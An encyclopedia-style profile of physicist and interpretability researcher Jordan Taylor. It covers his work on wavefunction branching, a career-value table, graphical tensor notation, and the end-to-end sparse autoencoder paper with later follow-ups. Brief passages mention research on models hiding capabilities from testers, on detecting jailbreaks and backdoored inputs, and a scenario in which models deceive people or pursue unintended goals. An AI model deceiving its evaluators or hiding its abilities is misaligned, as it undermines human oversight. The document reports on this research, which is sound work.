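# Jordan Taylor: from quantum physics at the University of Queensland to interpretability and AI evaluation research

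## From quantum physics at Queensland to AI safety, 2020 to early 2024

Jordan Taylor is a physicist who trained at the University of Queensland in Brisbane and now works as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. Most of his AI research is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs, and in AI evaluation, where he studies whether a model can hide its abilities from the people testing it.

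His doctorate, under the physicist Ian McCulloch, was on algorithms for simulating quantum systems. While studying physics, he also did an internship in machine learning and neuroscience in 2020 and 2021. In August 2022 he went to Berkeley for the second Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety. He then took part in the fifth round of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun supervised him there, and the work led to the paper by Braun, Taylor and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding out what a network represents. His next internship was at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, where he worked under Erik Jenner on flagging jailbreaks and backdoored inputs from unusual patterns inside a model. He then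 joined the UK institute.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, confirms that the fifth round was the winter one, with 63 scholars out of 429 applicants. DMANET's call for applications, *ML/AI Safety Research Program* (2023), gives the dates of the Berkeley phase as January 8 to March 17, 2024. It is less clear when Taylor finished his doctorate. He wrote in an earlier version of his forum profile that he was "finishing up" his PhD and, "predictably", moving into AI safety, and in the current version that he has "recently finished" the thesis. Neither version gives a date, but he was still writing up after he had started at the UK institute. Author indexes don't help with the chronology, because other researchers share his name. Two of the four publications that ML Anthology lists under "Taylor, Jordan" are versions of the sparse autoencoder paper. The other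 two, on visuomotor learning and on beneficial uses of generative AI, share no co-author or subject with his confirmed work.

### Tensor networks and wavefunction branches

Taylor's physics work was numerical from early on. He wrote code to calculate small frequency errors in strontium atomic clocks and found a way to parallelize a standard method for solving differential equations. His thesis took on a harder computing problem. Describing a quantum system of N particles, each with d possible states, generally takes dᴺ numbers, which is about a quadrillion for fifty two-state particles.

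A tensor network is a way around this. A tensor here is an array of numbers. A vector is a tensor with one index, a matrix has two, and the full quantum state of fifty particles has fifty. Physicists replace this large array with a chain of small ones, each sharing an index with its neighbors, so that multiplying the chain out would give back the original. To get the chain, they cut the system in two, write the state as a weighted sum of paired terms (one factor for each half), and drop the terms with small weights. Then they repeat the cut further along. If a hundred terms per cut are enough, the fifty particles need around a million numbers. Each cut must keep more terms when there is more entanglement, the quantum correlation between the two halves. In a system left to evolve, entanglement usually grows steadily with time, and the computation needed then grows exponentially with the time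 simulated.

Taylor and McCulloch (2023), in *Wavefunction branching*, started from this barrier and the puzzle of why a simulation should have to track all that entanglement when large objects behave classically. They considered whether a simulation could at some point replace the full quantum state with an ordinary probability distribution over simpler states ("branches") and continue with a sample of them. This replacement loses the relative phase between the branches, the information that makes interference possible and so distinguishes a superposition from a system that is simply in one branch or another. It is safe only if no feasible experiment could ever have measured that phase.

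The standard account of why phases become unmeasurable, decoherence, requires a division of the world into a system and its environment. In a closed system of identical particles there may be no natural place to draw the line. Taylor and McCulloch do without it and count operations instead. Take two candidate branches, |a⟩ and |b⟩, and ask for the smallest circuit U, built from gates on one or two particles at a time, that does each of two jobs:

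- To distinguish the branches, U must satisfy |⟨a|U|a⟩ − ⟨b|U|b⟩| ≥ 2Δ. A perfect circuit of this sort leaves |a⟩ alone and flips the sign of |b⟩.
- To interfere them, U must satisfy |⟨a|U|b⟩| + |⟨b|U|a⟩| ≥ 2Δ. A perfect circuit turns each branch into the other.

The number Δ, between 0 and 1, sets how well the circuit has to work. A decomposition is good when interfering the branches even slightly (Δ close to 0) takes many more gates than distinguishing them almost perfectly (Δ close to 1). For example, if a row of particles is in a superposition of "all zeros" and "all ones", looking at one particle tells the branches apart, but swapping them requires flipping every particle. In their summary for the version published in 2025, Taylor and McCulloch illustrate this with Schrödinger's cat, since checking whether a cat is alive is much easier than reviving a dead one.

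Although the difficulty of interference is what protects the swap, branches must also be easy to tell apart, because this rules out quantum error-correcting codes. A good code also makes interference difficult, but it does so to preserve the phase, which someone with the right equipment can still read out. Taylor and McCulloch also argue that branches, once formed, drift further apart for exponentially long times, and that each tends to be less entangled than the whole, which would be useful for simulation.

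Jess Riedel, a physicist who had earlier proposed his own definition of branches, gives the most detailed assessment in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025). He finds the criterion better motivated physically than its main rival, Don Weingarten's proposal to pick the branches by minimizing a single quantity. But he is troubled that it does not give a unique answer, since Taylor and McCulloch themselves show that one state can have several good decompositions that do not fit together. It also lacks a version compatible with relativity, and circuit complexity is generally infeasible to compute. An algorithm for longer simulations, the original aim, would therefore need a substitute for the definition that is easier to compute. In the 2025 version of their paper, Taylor and McCulloch still cite their own numerical evidence as a manuscript in preparation. Zeng, Labib and Russo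 (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, apply the same pair of conditions to thought experiments in which one observer treats another as a quantum system.

### Rats, and a table of opinions

Taylor first used interpretability in a neuroscience project. During his two-month internship at the machine-learning company Max Kelsen in 2020–21, he used recordings from a few neurons in rats' brains to predict when they were hearing beeps. Such a predictor can easily rely on quirks of one recording, and Taylor found interpretability tools vital for getting his models to work on new neurons, sessions, tones and rats.

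Taylor gave his reasons for changing fields in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their careers and money. He wrote it in 2022, most likely before August, since in a comment from around that time he says he will attend the Berkeley bootcamp "this August". The post is a table of the expected value of a career in AI safety, with a different set of opinions about AI and the future in each column. For each set, he estimated how likely safety researchers were to avert a disaster, divided that by the number of researchers, and weighted the result by the present and future lives at stake. Readers could enter their own numbers in a linked spreadsheet.

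He concluded that the work looks unimportant only to someone confident that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway. Taylor found that much certainty untenable. He said he had filled the table mostly with slow timelines to see how far his opinions would have to move before the career stopped looking good, so that he could commit to it and reconsider only every few years.

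His own forecast was for "strong AGI", which he defined as a system that can, perhaps after fine-tuning, accomplish most economically useful objectives more effectively than a very effective person in the relevant field. He gave it about a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50, but said he held these numbers very weakly and based them largely on priors. The hurdles he saw were long-term planning, a model of the world that the system can update as it runs, and enough data and computing power. If AGI did come, he put 40% on several teams getting there over a few years, 25% on a single team doing so, 15% on an unexpected breakthrough and 20% on something slower. Many forecasters now expect AGI considerably sooner. Taylor does not seem to have published a later forecast; his forum posts from 2025 and 2026 report experiments.

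His account of how things might go wrong is the part of the post that has aged best. He doubted that anyone would knowingly release a crude, single-minded optimizer. He thought it more likely that training would produce a system whose goals differed slightly from the intended ones, because training selects for good behavior on the training data and many different goals can produce that behavior. In this scenario, weaker models would show warning signs by deceiving people or competently pursuing the wrong goal. Developers would then apply a fix that turned out to be "more of a bandaid than anticipated, until too late". He added that nobody could yet read a model's goals by looking inside it, so its behavior was the only evidence of them.

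Readers found real faults in the arithmetic. One pointed out that Taylor had calculated an average where he needed a margin. If a community of 1,000 has a 10% chance of averting disaster, its average member accounts for 0.01%, but the thousandth member adds less than that, since 500 people would probably have had well over half the chance. The commenter suggested spreading the credit over successive doublings of effort instead, and guessed that the answer might be only a bit smaller. Taylor added a correction factor to the spreadsheet, which assumes that each new recruit contributes less than the one before along an exponential curve. He set the steepness of the curve by asking what would happen if the community were half its size. If half the community would achieve three quarters of what the whole achieves, the next recruit contributes a little over a quarter of the average. Reducing the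 estimate by a factor of about four does not overturn the conclusion, because it rests on the size of the whole future.

Another reader raised a more serious objection, that safety research could backfire by giving decision-makers a false sense of security, drawing more people into building powerful AI, or spreading dangerous ideas. Taylor had written that such effects were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. He changed this to say that they might, that researchers should try to foresee them, and that they would have to be "pretty darn negative" to cancel out a real reduction in the risk of extinction. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because an enormous future multiplies harm as much as benefit. The whole table therefore depends on whether the research does more good than harm, which is the point in dispute. Taylor was more modest about what the table could compare. When someone remarked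 that work on preventing pandemics, for example, might score just as high, he agreed and said that his own alternative had been an ordinary career in academia or something like it.

### A notation for looking inside transformers

Taylor's first contribution to interpretability was a 2023 tutorial on the forum LessWrong, *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, which drew on his physics. He adapted much of its first half from the introduction to his thesis. The paper version, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, followed in February 2024. In it, Taylor (2024) argues that because deep learning consists almost entirely of operations on tensors, people trying to reverse-engineer a network should have a good way to draw those operations.

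In the notation, which goes back to the physicist Roger Penrose in 1971, a tensor is drawn as a shape with one "leg" for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means setting their indices equal, multiplying, and adding up over all their values. The simplest useful case is matrix multiplication, Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ, which is drawn by joining the right leg of A to the left leg of B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Two legs remain free in the drawing, so the result is a matrix. The drawing hardly saves effort for two matrices. It is more useful in another of Taylor's examples, which multiplies ten tensors and sums over thirteen indices. The formula is close to unreadable, but the drawing has no free legs, so the answer must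 be a single number.

Quantum mechanics is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. If neural networks were also linear, all their layers would collapse into one matrix. They avoid this by applying nonlinear functions between the multiplications, but tensor network notation cannot express these functions. Taylor draws each one as a "bubble" around the tensors that feed into it. Everything inside the bubble must be multiplied into one tensor before the function acts, so the bubbles fix the order of the calculation, which is free in a pure tensor network.

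He then draws GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as a single diagram. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, including those in the residual stream. The 768 numbers can be thought of as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and much of interpretability depends on the hope that certain directions in this space have a meaning. One direction might stand for French text, for instance. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction they take to stand for one thing the network represents.

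Attention layers are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. Each has several parallel "heads", twelve in GPT-2. A head first computes a table of weights, the attention pattern, in which the entry Aᵢⱼ sets how much token i receives from token j. It then adds yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to the stream, where xⱼ is the vector for token j and W is a fixed matrix learned in training. This formula is linear in the vectors x only if A is held fixed. The head computes A from those same vectors, so the input is multiplied by itself, and computing A also involves a nonlinear function.

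Following earlier work at Anthropic, Taylor freezes the attention pattern by running the network on a text, recording the numbers in A, and treating them as constants from then on. Now x appears only once in the formula, so doubling x doubles y. Apart from a rescaling step that Taylor sets aside, the layer becomes an ordinary tensor network with no bubbles, in which A moves content between positions and W changes the content without moving it. However, a frozen pattern holds for only one text, and it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

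Once layers are linear, one can multiply out a stack of them and examine the terms separately, much as physicists expand a complicated interaction into simpler pieces. Two attention layers give ten terms, even before they are split by head. The number grows exponentially with depth, so the method is useful only if a few terms account for most of the result. Taylor hopes they will, because each head writes to only a small part of the stream, but says this has to be checked by experiment.

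His worked example is an induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated phrase. Given "The quick brown fox [...] the quick brown", it should produce "fox". A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "fox" also encodes "brown". A head in the second layer, at the final "brown", attends to the position that encodes a matching previous token and copies "fox" from it. Taylor built this circuit by hand from nearly trivial matrices and tested it on six random vectors repeated three times. As intended, it attended to the tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This shows that a very simple circuit can continue a repeated sequence, though Taylor notes that trained networks contain messier versions.

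The 2022 worry about backfiring came up again with the tutorial, this time about Taylor's own work. A notation that helps people understand networks may also help them build stronger ones. In the forum version, Taylor called the material dual-use and asked readers to vote on whether publishing it would do net harm.

There are few published assessments of the post. On the forum, the developer of a software library for tensor diagrams called it beautiful, and another reader pointed out a product drawn the wrong way round, which Taylor acknowledged. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), a blog post written for interpretability researchers, is more critical. It says that an existing "interpretability specific introduction", most likely Taylor's although it does not name him, contains too little about structure and algorithms. If it does mean Taylor's post, the criticism is partly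 fair. He explains how to compress a tensor into a chain, but when he gets to transformers he only draws and rearranges them, and the one calculation he runs is on the toy circuit.

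## The sparse autoencoder paper with Apollo Research, 2024

Taylor's next paper studied a trained language model instead of a hand-built circuit. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features. Taylor worked on it through MATS with Dan Braun, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey, all of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. According to Apollo Research's summary, an interpretability workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper as a spotlight. NeurIPS, another leading conference, published it later in 2024.

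The May 2024 version lists each person's contributions. Sharkey originated the idea, designed most of the experiments and drafted the text, with substantial input from Braun. Braun led the analysis and the writing of a software library, and Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill contributed significantly to both. Taylor led the automated scoring of how interpretable the features are and a study of feature clusters in one layer of the model. The four thank Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim for discussions and comments on drafts.

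### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. This can work because only a few features matter for any given piece of text, so features whose directions overlap slightly rarely interfere. But it also means that a single activation value seldom has a clear meaning. An SAE is meant to recover the separate features from the activations.

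The SAEs in the paper take the 768 numbers that GPT-2 keeps for one token, written a, and process them in two steps:

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ). The matrix Wₑ has one row per feature, so this gives every feature a score. ReLU changes negative scores to zero, which switches most features off.
- The decoder computes â = Dᵀf + b_d. The matrix D is the dictionary, and each of its rows is the direction of one feature, with length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's score and adds up the results.

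With tens of thousands of features available to describe 768 numbers, there are endless ways to reproduce an activation exactly. Training chooses among them using a sparsity penalty on the sum of the scores, written ‖f‖₁. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reproduce it exactly using (1, 0) and (0, 1) with scores of 3 and 4, or (0.6, 0.8) alone with a score of 5. The scores add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty favors the single feature. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the scores smaller.

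### Three things to train it for

The standard SAE, which the paper calls local, learns to reproduce the activations of the layer it reads:

Local loss = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and φ sets the weight given to sparsity. Braun and colleagues object that a low error does not show that the features matter to the network's output. For example, an activation might have a component of size 10 that later layers ignore and another of size 0.5 that they depend on. Getting the large one wrong by 10% adds 1 to the squared error, while leaving out the small one adds only 0.25. A local SAE with too few features to capture both accurately would therefore drop the small one, even though later layers depend on it.

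This would do no harm if activations were built from a fixed, fairly small set of true features, since the SAE would simply find them. But in earlier work at Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had seen "feature splitting", in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Taken to the limit, a dictionary could hold a separate entry for every piece of data. It would reproduce the activations perfectly and explain nothing. (Later training recipes, such as the one that Olmo, Wilson and colleagues propose in *Features that Make a Difference*, start from much the same complaint.)

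An end-to-end SAE learns from the network's output instead. The researchers replace a with â, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the resulting predictions for the next token, ŷ, with the original predictions, y:

End-to-end loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. If the original network gives "fox" 80% and "dog" 20%, and the altered one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. Training reduces this divergence by changing only the SAE, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Earlier work on a similar idea, codebook features, trained the network along with the codebook, which changes the network one is trying to interpret.

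The trouble is that a network may be able to reach the same output by a different route. The SAE might, for instance, exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else. So Braun and colleagues added a term that keeps the later activations close to their original values:

End-to-end + downstream loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers in between. The weight β sets how much the later activations count. The loss leaves out the error at layer l itself, so the SAE can drop information that no later layer needs. The extra term is a compromise, because it can also reward features that matter little to the output.

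The experiments showed that the worry was justified. After a purely end-to-end SAE, activations in every later layer were much further from the originals than after a local one, although the network's output was about as good. The end-to-end SAE's own output was also far too small. At layer 6 it averaged 31% of the length of the original vector, against 92% for the local SAE. The network still works because it rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. But later layers add their results to the stream at roughly full size, so new information makes up a larger share of it. With the downstream term, activations in the later layers were about as close to the originals as with a local SAE.

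### Results on GPT-2

The main experiments used GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero, with 46,080 dictionary entries (60 for each of the 768 numbers in each activation). They trained on 400,000 samples of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 410 million tokens in total. For each type of SAE, they varied the sparsity penalty and recorded three results, all of which are better when lower. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The number of live features is how many dictionary entries activate at least once in 500,000 tokens. The cross-entropy (CE) loss increase is how much worse the network predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activations.

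At layer 6, they picked one SAE of each type so that the loss increases were similar:

| SAE | L0 | Live features | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT-2's own loss on this text is 3.139, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 4.3% (as a geometric mean). An increase of 0.145 lowers that to about 3.7%. For this performance, the end-to-end SAE needs only 40% as many active features as the local one. The downstream version needs 53%, slightly short of the paper's headline claim that local SAEs need more than twice as many. But it also harms the predictions less, so its advantage is larger than this comparison shows. The downstream version also has by far the fewest live features.

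At roughly equal L0, a local SAE with 42.8 active features raises the loss by 0.228, while an end-to-end SAE with 39.7 raises it by 0.099, less than half as much. However, the end-to-end SAE in this pair has more live features, 25,000 against 21,000, so the claim that end-to-end training needs fewer features in total holds for SAEs that perform equally well but not for those that are equally sparse.

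Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. At layer 10, where local SAEs do worst, the local SAE used 162.7 active features and the end-to-end SAE used 62.3 for a similar increase in loss.

End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. On one A100, a data-center GPU, the layer 6 runs took 4 hours 45 minutes for the local SAE and about 11 hours 20 minutes for each end-to-end SAE. In a talk in October 2024, Braun put the slowdown at 2.5 times. The extra computing time does not explain the results, because local SAEs barely improved with twice the data or a dictionary two thirds larger. The comparison was fair to the local method, since the team had chosen the architecture and most training settings to suit that method.

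Goldowsky-Dill found the most direct support for the complaint about local SAEs. On a map of the layer 10 features, one region held 593 features from the local SAE and 2 from the downstream version. The 593 had no common meaning, but they all pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. He then replaced each activation's value along that direction with the value from an unrelated text, at every position except the first. The network's output hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variation. So the local SAE had used hundreds of features to represent a direction with little effect on the output, though they were only about 2% of its live dictionary.

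### Taylor's two analyses

A sparser description is of little use if nobody can tell what its features mean, so Taylor checked whether the gains had made the features harder to interpret. He took about 200 random features from each SAE. For each one, he gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, five passages on which the feature was most active and had it write an explanation of the feature. He then used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to predict from the explanation how active the feature would be on 20 other passages drawn from those that activate it most. More accurate predictions produced a higher score.

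Taylor compared the downstream version with local SAEs, once at similar L0 and once at similar loss increase. A positive number means that the downstream features scored higher:

| Layer | Difference at similar L0 | Difference at similar CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (p = 0.61) | 0.08 (p = 0.0057) |
| 6 | −0.01 (p = 0.71) | 0.10 (p = 0.00044) |
| 10 | 0.03 (p = 0.33) | 0.02 (p = 0.41) |

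The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. At layers 2 and 6, the advantage at similar loss is statistically significant even after correcting for Taylor's six tests. But it may come more from sparsity than from the new training goal, since the local SAEs in those pairs had about twice as many active features, and the advantage disappears when the number of active features is similar. Layer 10 doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because the local SAE there had more than twice as many active features and still scored about the same.

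The results suggest that the downstream version is about as interpretable as a local SAE, though with 200 features per SAE, Taylor could not have detected a small loss. At layer 6 and similar L0, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.05. The comparison leaves out purely end-to-end SAEs. The test passages all came from those on which a feature was most active, so the scores show little about what its weaker activations mean. Braun and colleagues call the score imperfect but useful as an unbiased check.

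Taylor's other analysis was more qualitative. He used UMAP, which places similar high-dimensional vectors close together on a flat map, to plot the layer 6 features of the local and downstream SAEs. He then described the features in seven regions of the map.

Two of the regions suggest that the downstream SAE splits its features less. In one, all the features respond to words such as "by". The 20 downstream features each respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts, while the 31 local ones are more specific, with separate features for "led by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "step-by-step", among others. In the other region, where the features respond to "at", the downstream SAE has 11 features and the local one has 19, including one for phrases like "announced at" and another for "at" in technical writing. The narrowness of the local features is better evidence than their number,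 because the local SAE has about 1.7 times as many live features overall and the ratios in these regions are 1.6 and 1.7.

A third region is more lopsided, with 67 local features and 3 downstream ones. These features help predict words that open a new sentence, such as "However" or "Finally". One local feature does this after full stops in technical text, and another does it after full stops in baking recipes. GPT-2 seems unlikely to need a separate mechanism for recipes, although Taylor did not test that.

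Other regions suggest the opposite. In one, whose features mostly respond to the marker between documents, the downstream SAE has 48 features and the local SAE has 2. In another, the downstream features may be more specific than the local ones. Taylor also chose the regions by eye and interpreted them knowing which SAE each feature came from. The paper says only that the "by" cluster "potentially suggests" more splitting.

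A measurement across the whole dictionary is consistent with his view, but the effect looks small. Features that result from splitting tend to point in similar directions, so one can estimate splitting from the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbor (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). On average, this similarity is only 0.04 higher for the local SAE than for the downstream one, and 0.166 higher than for the purely end-to-end SAE.

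### Objections and limits

Researchers had been judging SAEs by the increase in CE loss, and end-to-end training optimizes something very close to that measure. Braun and colleagues themselves raise the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of what a network does, so it makes sense to aim for that directly. This is a good defense of the target, but it doesn't show that an SAE reaches the target the way the network does, and the purely end-to-end SAEs evidently did not do so the same way.

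In the NeurIPS version, Braun and colleagues added a test of something other than the training goal. They checked whether GPT-2 could still match verbs to subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", with an SAE inserted. A score of 100% means that the model's preference for the right verb form is unchanged, on average. No type of SAE was consistently best. On sentences like the one about the secretaries, with SAEs of similar L0, the downstream version scored 79% at layer 6 and the local one 93%. At layer 10, the downstream version scored 107% and the local one 78%. The purely end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few features to get a high score at layer 6, but the downstream version was no better than the local one in this respect. Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end SAEs "do not provide an obvious benefit" on these tasks, and suggest that such tests may be too noisy unless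 the results of many are averaged.

The original complaint may also matter less in practice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which came out a month later, cites the complaint but reports that reconstruction error and KL divergence follow a clean power law when L0 is fixed and only the size of the SAE changes. In that setting, an SAE that reproduces activations better also preserves the output better. But this relationship can fail when L0 changes, and it does not show that a local SAE would match an end-to-end one of the same size.

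A more basic problem with the purely end-to-end method is that its features depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. When the team trained two of these SAEs that differed only in the seed, L0 and the loss increase were almost the same, but the feature directions were quite different. Local SAEs and the downstream version found similar features with each seed. If many different dictionaries preserve the output equally well, there is little reason to think that any one of them lists the features the network uses.

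A reader of the paper's announcement on LessWrong called this "quite the bummer" and suspected that the features might still respond to the same tokens, even if they pointed in different directions. Braun told him where to find the SAEs from different seeds, and the reader compared which tokens activated each feature. The overlap was much lower for the end-to-end SAEs than for the others, which supported the paper's finding and ruled out his alternative explanation. He also noticed that the paper's similarity measure gives different results depending on which of two dictionaries one starts from. When he compared different types of SAE using one-to-one matches, the results still supported the same conclusion.

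The downstream version avoids the problem with seeds and is better supported by the evidence, but the team did little to tune it. The same reader asked whether the team had tried matching only the next layer or the next few, and noted that it had left further training of a finished local SAE for future work. Braun replied that they had not experimented much with the setup, and that he expected mixing the two kinds of training to save a lot of time. The team also ran no significance tests across seeds on its main performance comparisons because of the computation required, although the gaps are large.

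Most of these 2024 results come from the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what current models have. The only other model in the paper, Tinystories-1M, has one million parameters and was trained on short, simple stories. End-to-end training had an advantage there too, but most of those runs did not include the downstream version. Braun and colleagues say their results still need testing on models of other sizes and designs, and on parts of a network other than the residual stream.

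## How the end-to-end method fared after 2024

The main practical drawback of end-to-end training was the extra compute it required. Taylor wrote on his website that he and his co-authors believed best practice would probably be to train SAEs with the ordinary local loss first, then fine-tune them with the downstream end-to-end loss, which would avoid most of that compute. Later work mostly supports this order. A short final phase of end-to-end fine-tuning usually preserves the network's predictions as well as full end-to-end training does, but the evidence that it also produces better features is much weaker.

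### The cheaper recipe

A local SAE needs only the activations of one layer, so researchers can run the network up to that layer, save the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for as many SAEs as they like. End-to-end training rules out these shortcuts. Each step runs the network twice, once with the SAE and once without, and then passes the training signal back through the later layers. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, counts this as four times the computation of a plain run. For an SAE in the middle of the network, local training can stop each run halfway, which halves the computation, and sharing the saved activations among six SAEs divides it by six. Running the network for end-to-end training can therefore take up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation as running it for local training.

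Karvonen trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and used an end-to-end loss for only the last 25 million. If a plain run takes one unit of compute per token and an end-to-end run takes four, this comes to 475 + 4 × 25 = 575 million units, compared with 2,000 million for using the end-to-end loss throughout. Total time fell by only about half, because training the SAE itself takes the same time either way and he did not stop the local runs halfway.

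His main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model many times larger than GPT2-small, and SAEs with about 65,000 features. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the K highest scores and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, the fine-tuned SAEs preserved the model's predictions at least as well as fully end-to-end ones. With 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAEs did worse, though they were still improving when training ended. At 160, even a local SAE matched or slightly beat the fully end-to-end one. Fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the loss increase that local SAEs cause.

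The loss in the final phase was:

Fine-tuning loss = ½ × (‖a − â‖² + α × KL(ŷ, y))

Karvonen reset α for every batch so that the KL divergence multiplied by α equaled the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, for example, α is 400 and the total is still 200. This keeps any sparsity penalty at the same relative weight as before, so nobody has to tune it again.

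Karvonen's loss differs slightly from the one Taylor had in mind. It penalizes the error at the SAE's own layer, which the 2024 downstream loss leaves out. The "end-to-end" training that Karvonen compares it with penalizes this error too. His results therefore support the idea of a short final phase, but they don't test the downstream loss.

Karvonen's side experiments suggest why so little fine-tuning is enough. When he restricted the change to the SAE's weights to a rank-2 update of each matrix, a very limited change, he still got more than half of the benefit. Small corrections applied after the SAE gave about 60% of it, and adding them to a fine-tuned SAE gained almost nothing. He concludes that local SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. This is some evidence against the stronger form of the 2024 complaint, that local training learns the wrong features, because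 wrong features should be harder to repair. But at least half of the loss increase remained after fine-tuning, and some of that could come from the features themselves.

Two months earlier, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, had reversed the procedure. They froze a finished local SAE and trained small additions to the language model's own weights, so that its predictions with the SAE inserted moved back toward the originals. On Gemma-2-2B, this reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while a purely end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. End-to-end training was still faster than local training, despite its slower steps, reaching a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours against 59. On Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, the end-to-end SAE also ended with a lower loss than the adapted model. The drawback of adapting the model, as with codebook features, is that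 it changes the model itself. Karvonen's fine-tuning did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B without changing the model.

At least one prominent project has used the recipe. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned "a select few" using a version of Karvonen's loss with an adjustable weight on the KL term, and they credit both him and the 2024 paper. They give no separate results for these SAEs, so the release is evidence that the method is practical on larger models but not that it helped.

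### Effect on the output and quality of features

Later experiments have supported the criticism behind end-to-end training. Olmo and colleagues nudged GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that nudges of the same size could differ in their effect on the model's loss by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on direction. In tests built on formal languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most features of standard SAEs had no causal effect on what the model computed. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) gives two examples in which an SAE at layer 12 made the model predict "!" instead of completing a simple deduction, while an SAE at layer 24 stayed much closer to the original model.

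It is less clear that end-to-end training finds more influential features. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested the layer 6 SAEs from the original 2024 paper by pushing activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. Among SAEs with about 30 active features, the purely end-to-end features had the least effect. Local features also had more effect than features from the downstream version for small pushes, though the gap shrank for larger ones.

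This result is surprising because the method was meant to find functionally important features. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that purely end-to-end features point more evenly in all directions, including ones that real activations seldom use, but they are unsure how far this applies to the downstream version. They also note that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with the same number of features. The test is also limited because it used only features that were inactive on the text in question. It therefore measures what happens when someone forces a feature on, and a feature could still be important in the contexts where it normally appears.

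Karvonen's results on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, are also mixed. Four of the tests matter here:

- Sparse probing checks whether single features track known concepts.
- RAVEL checks whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether switching off features can remove a misleading association from a classifier.
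- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off features can damage the classifier for one concept and spare the rest.

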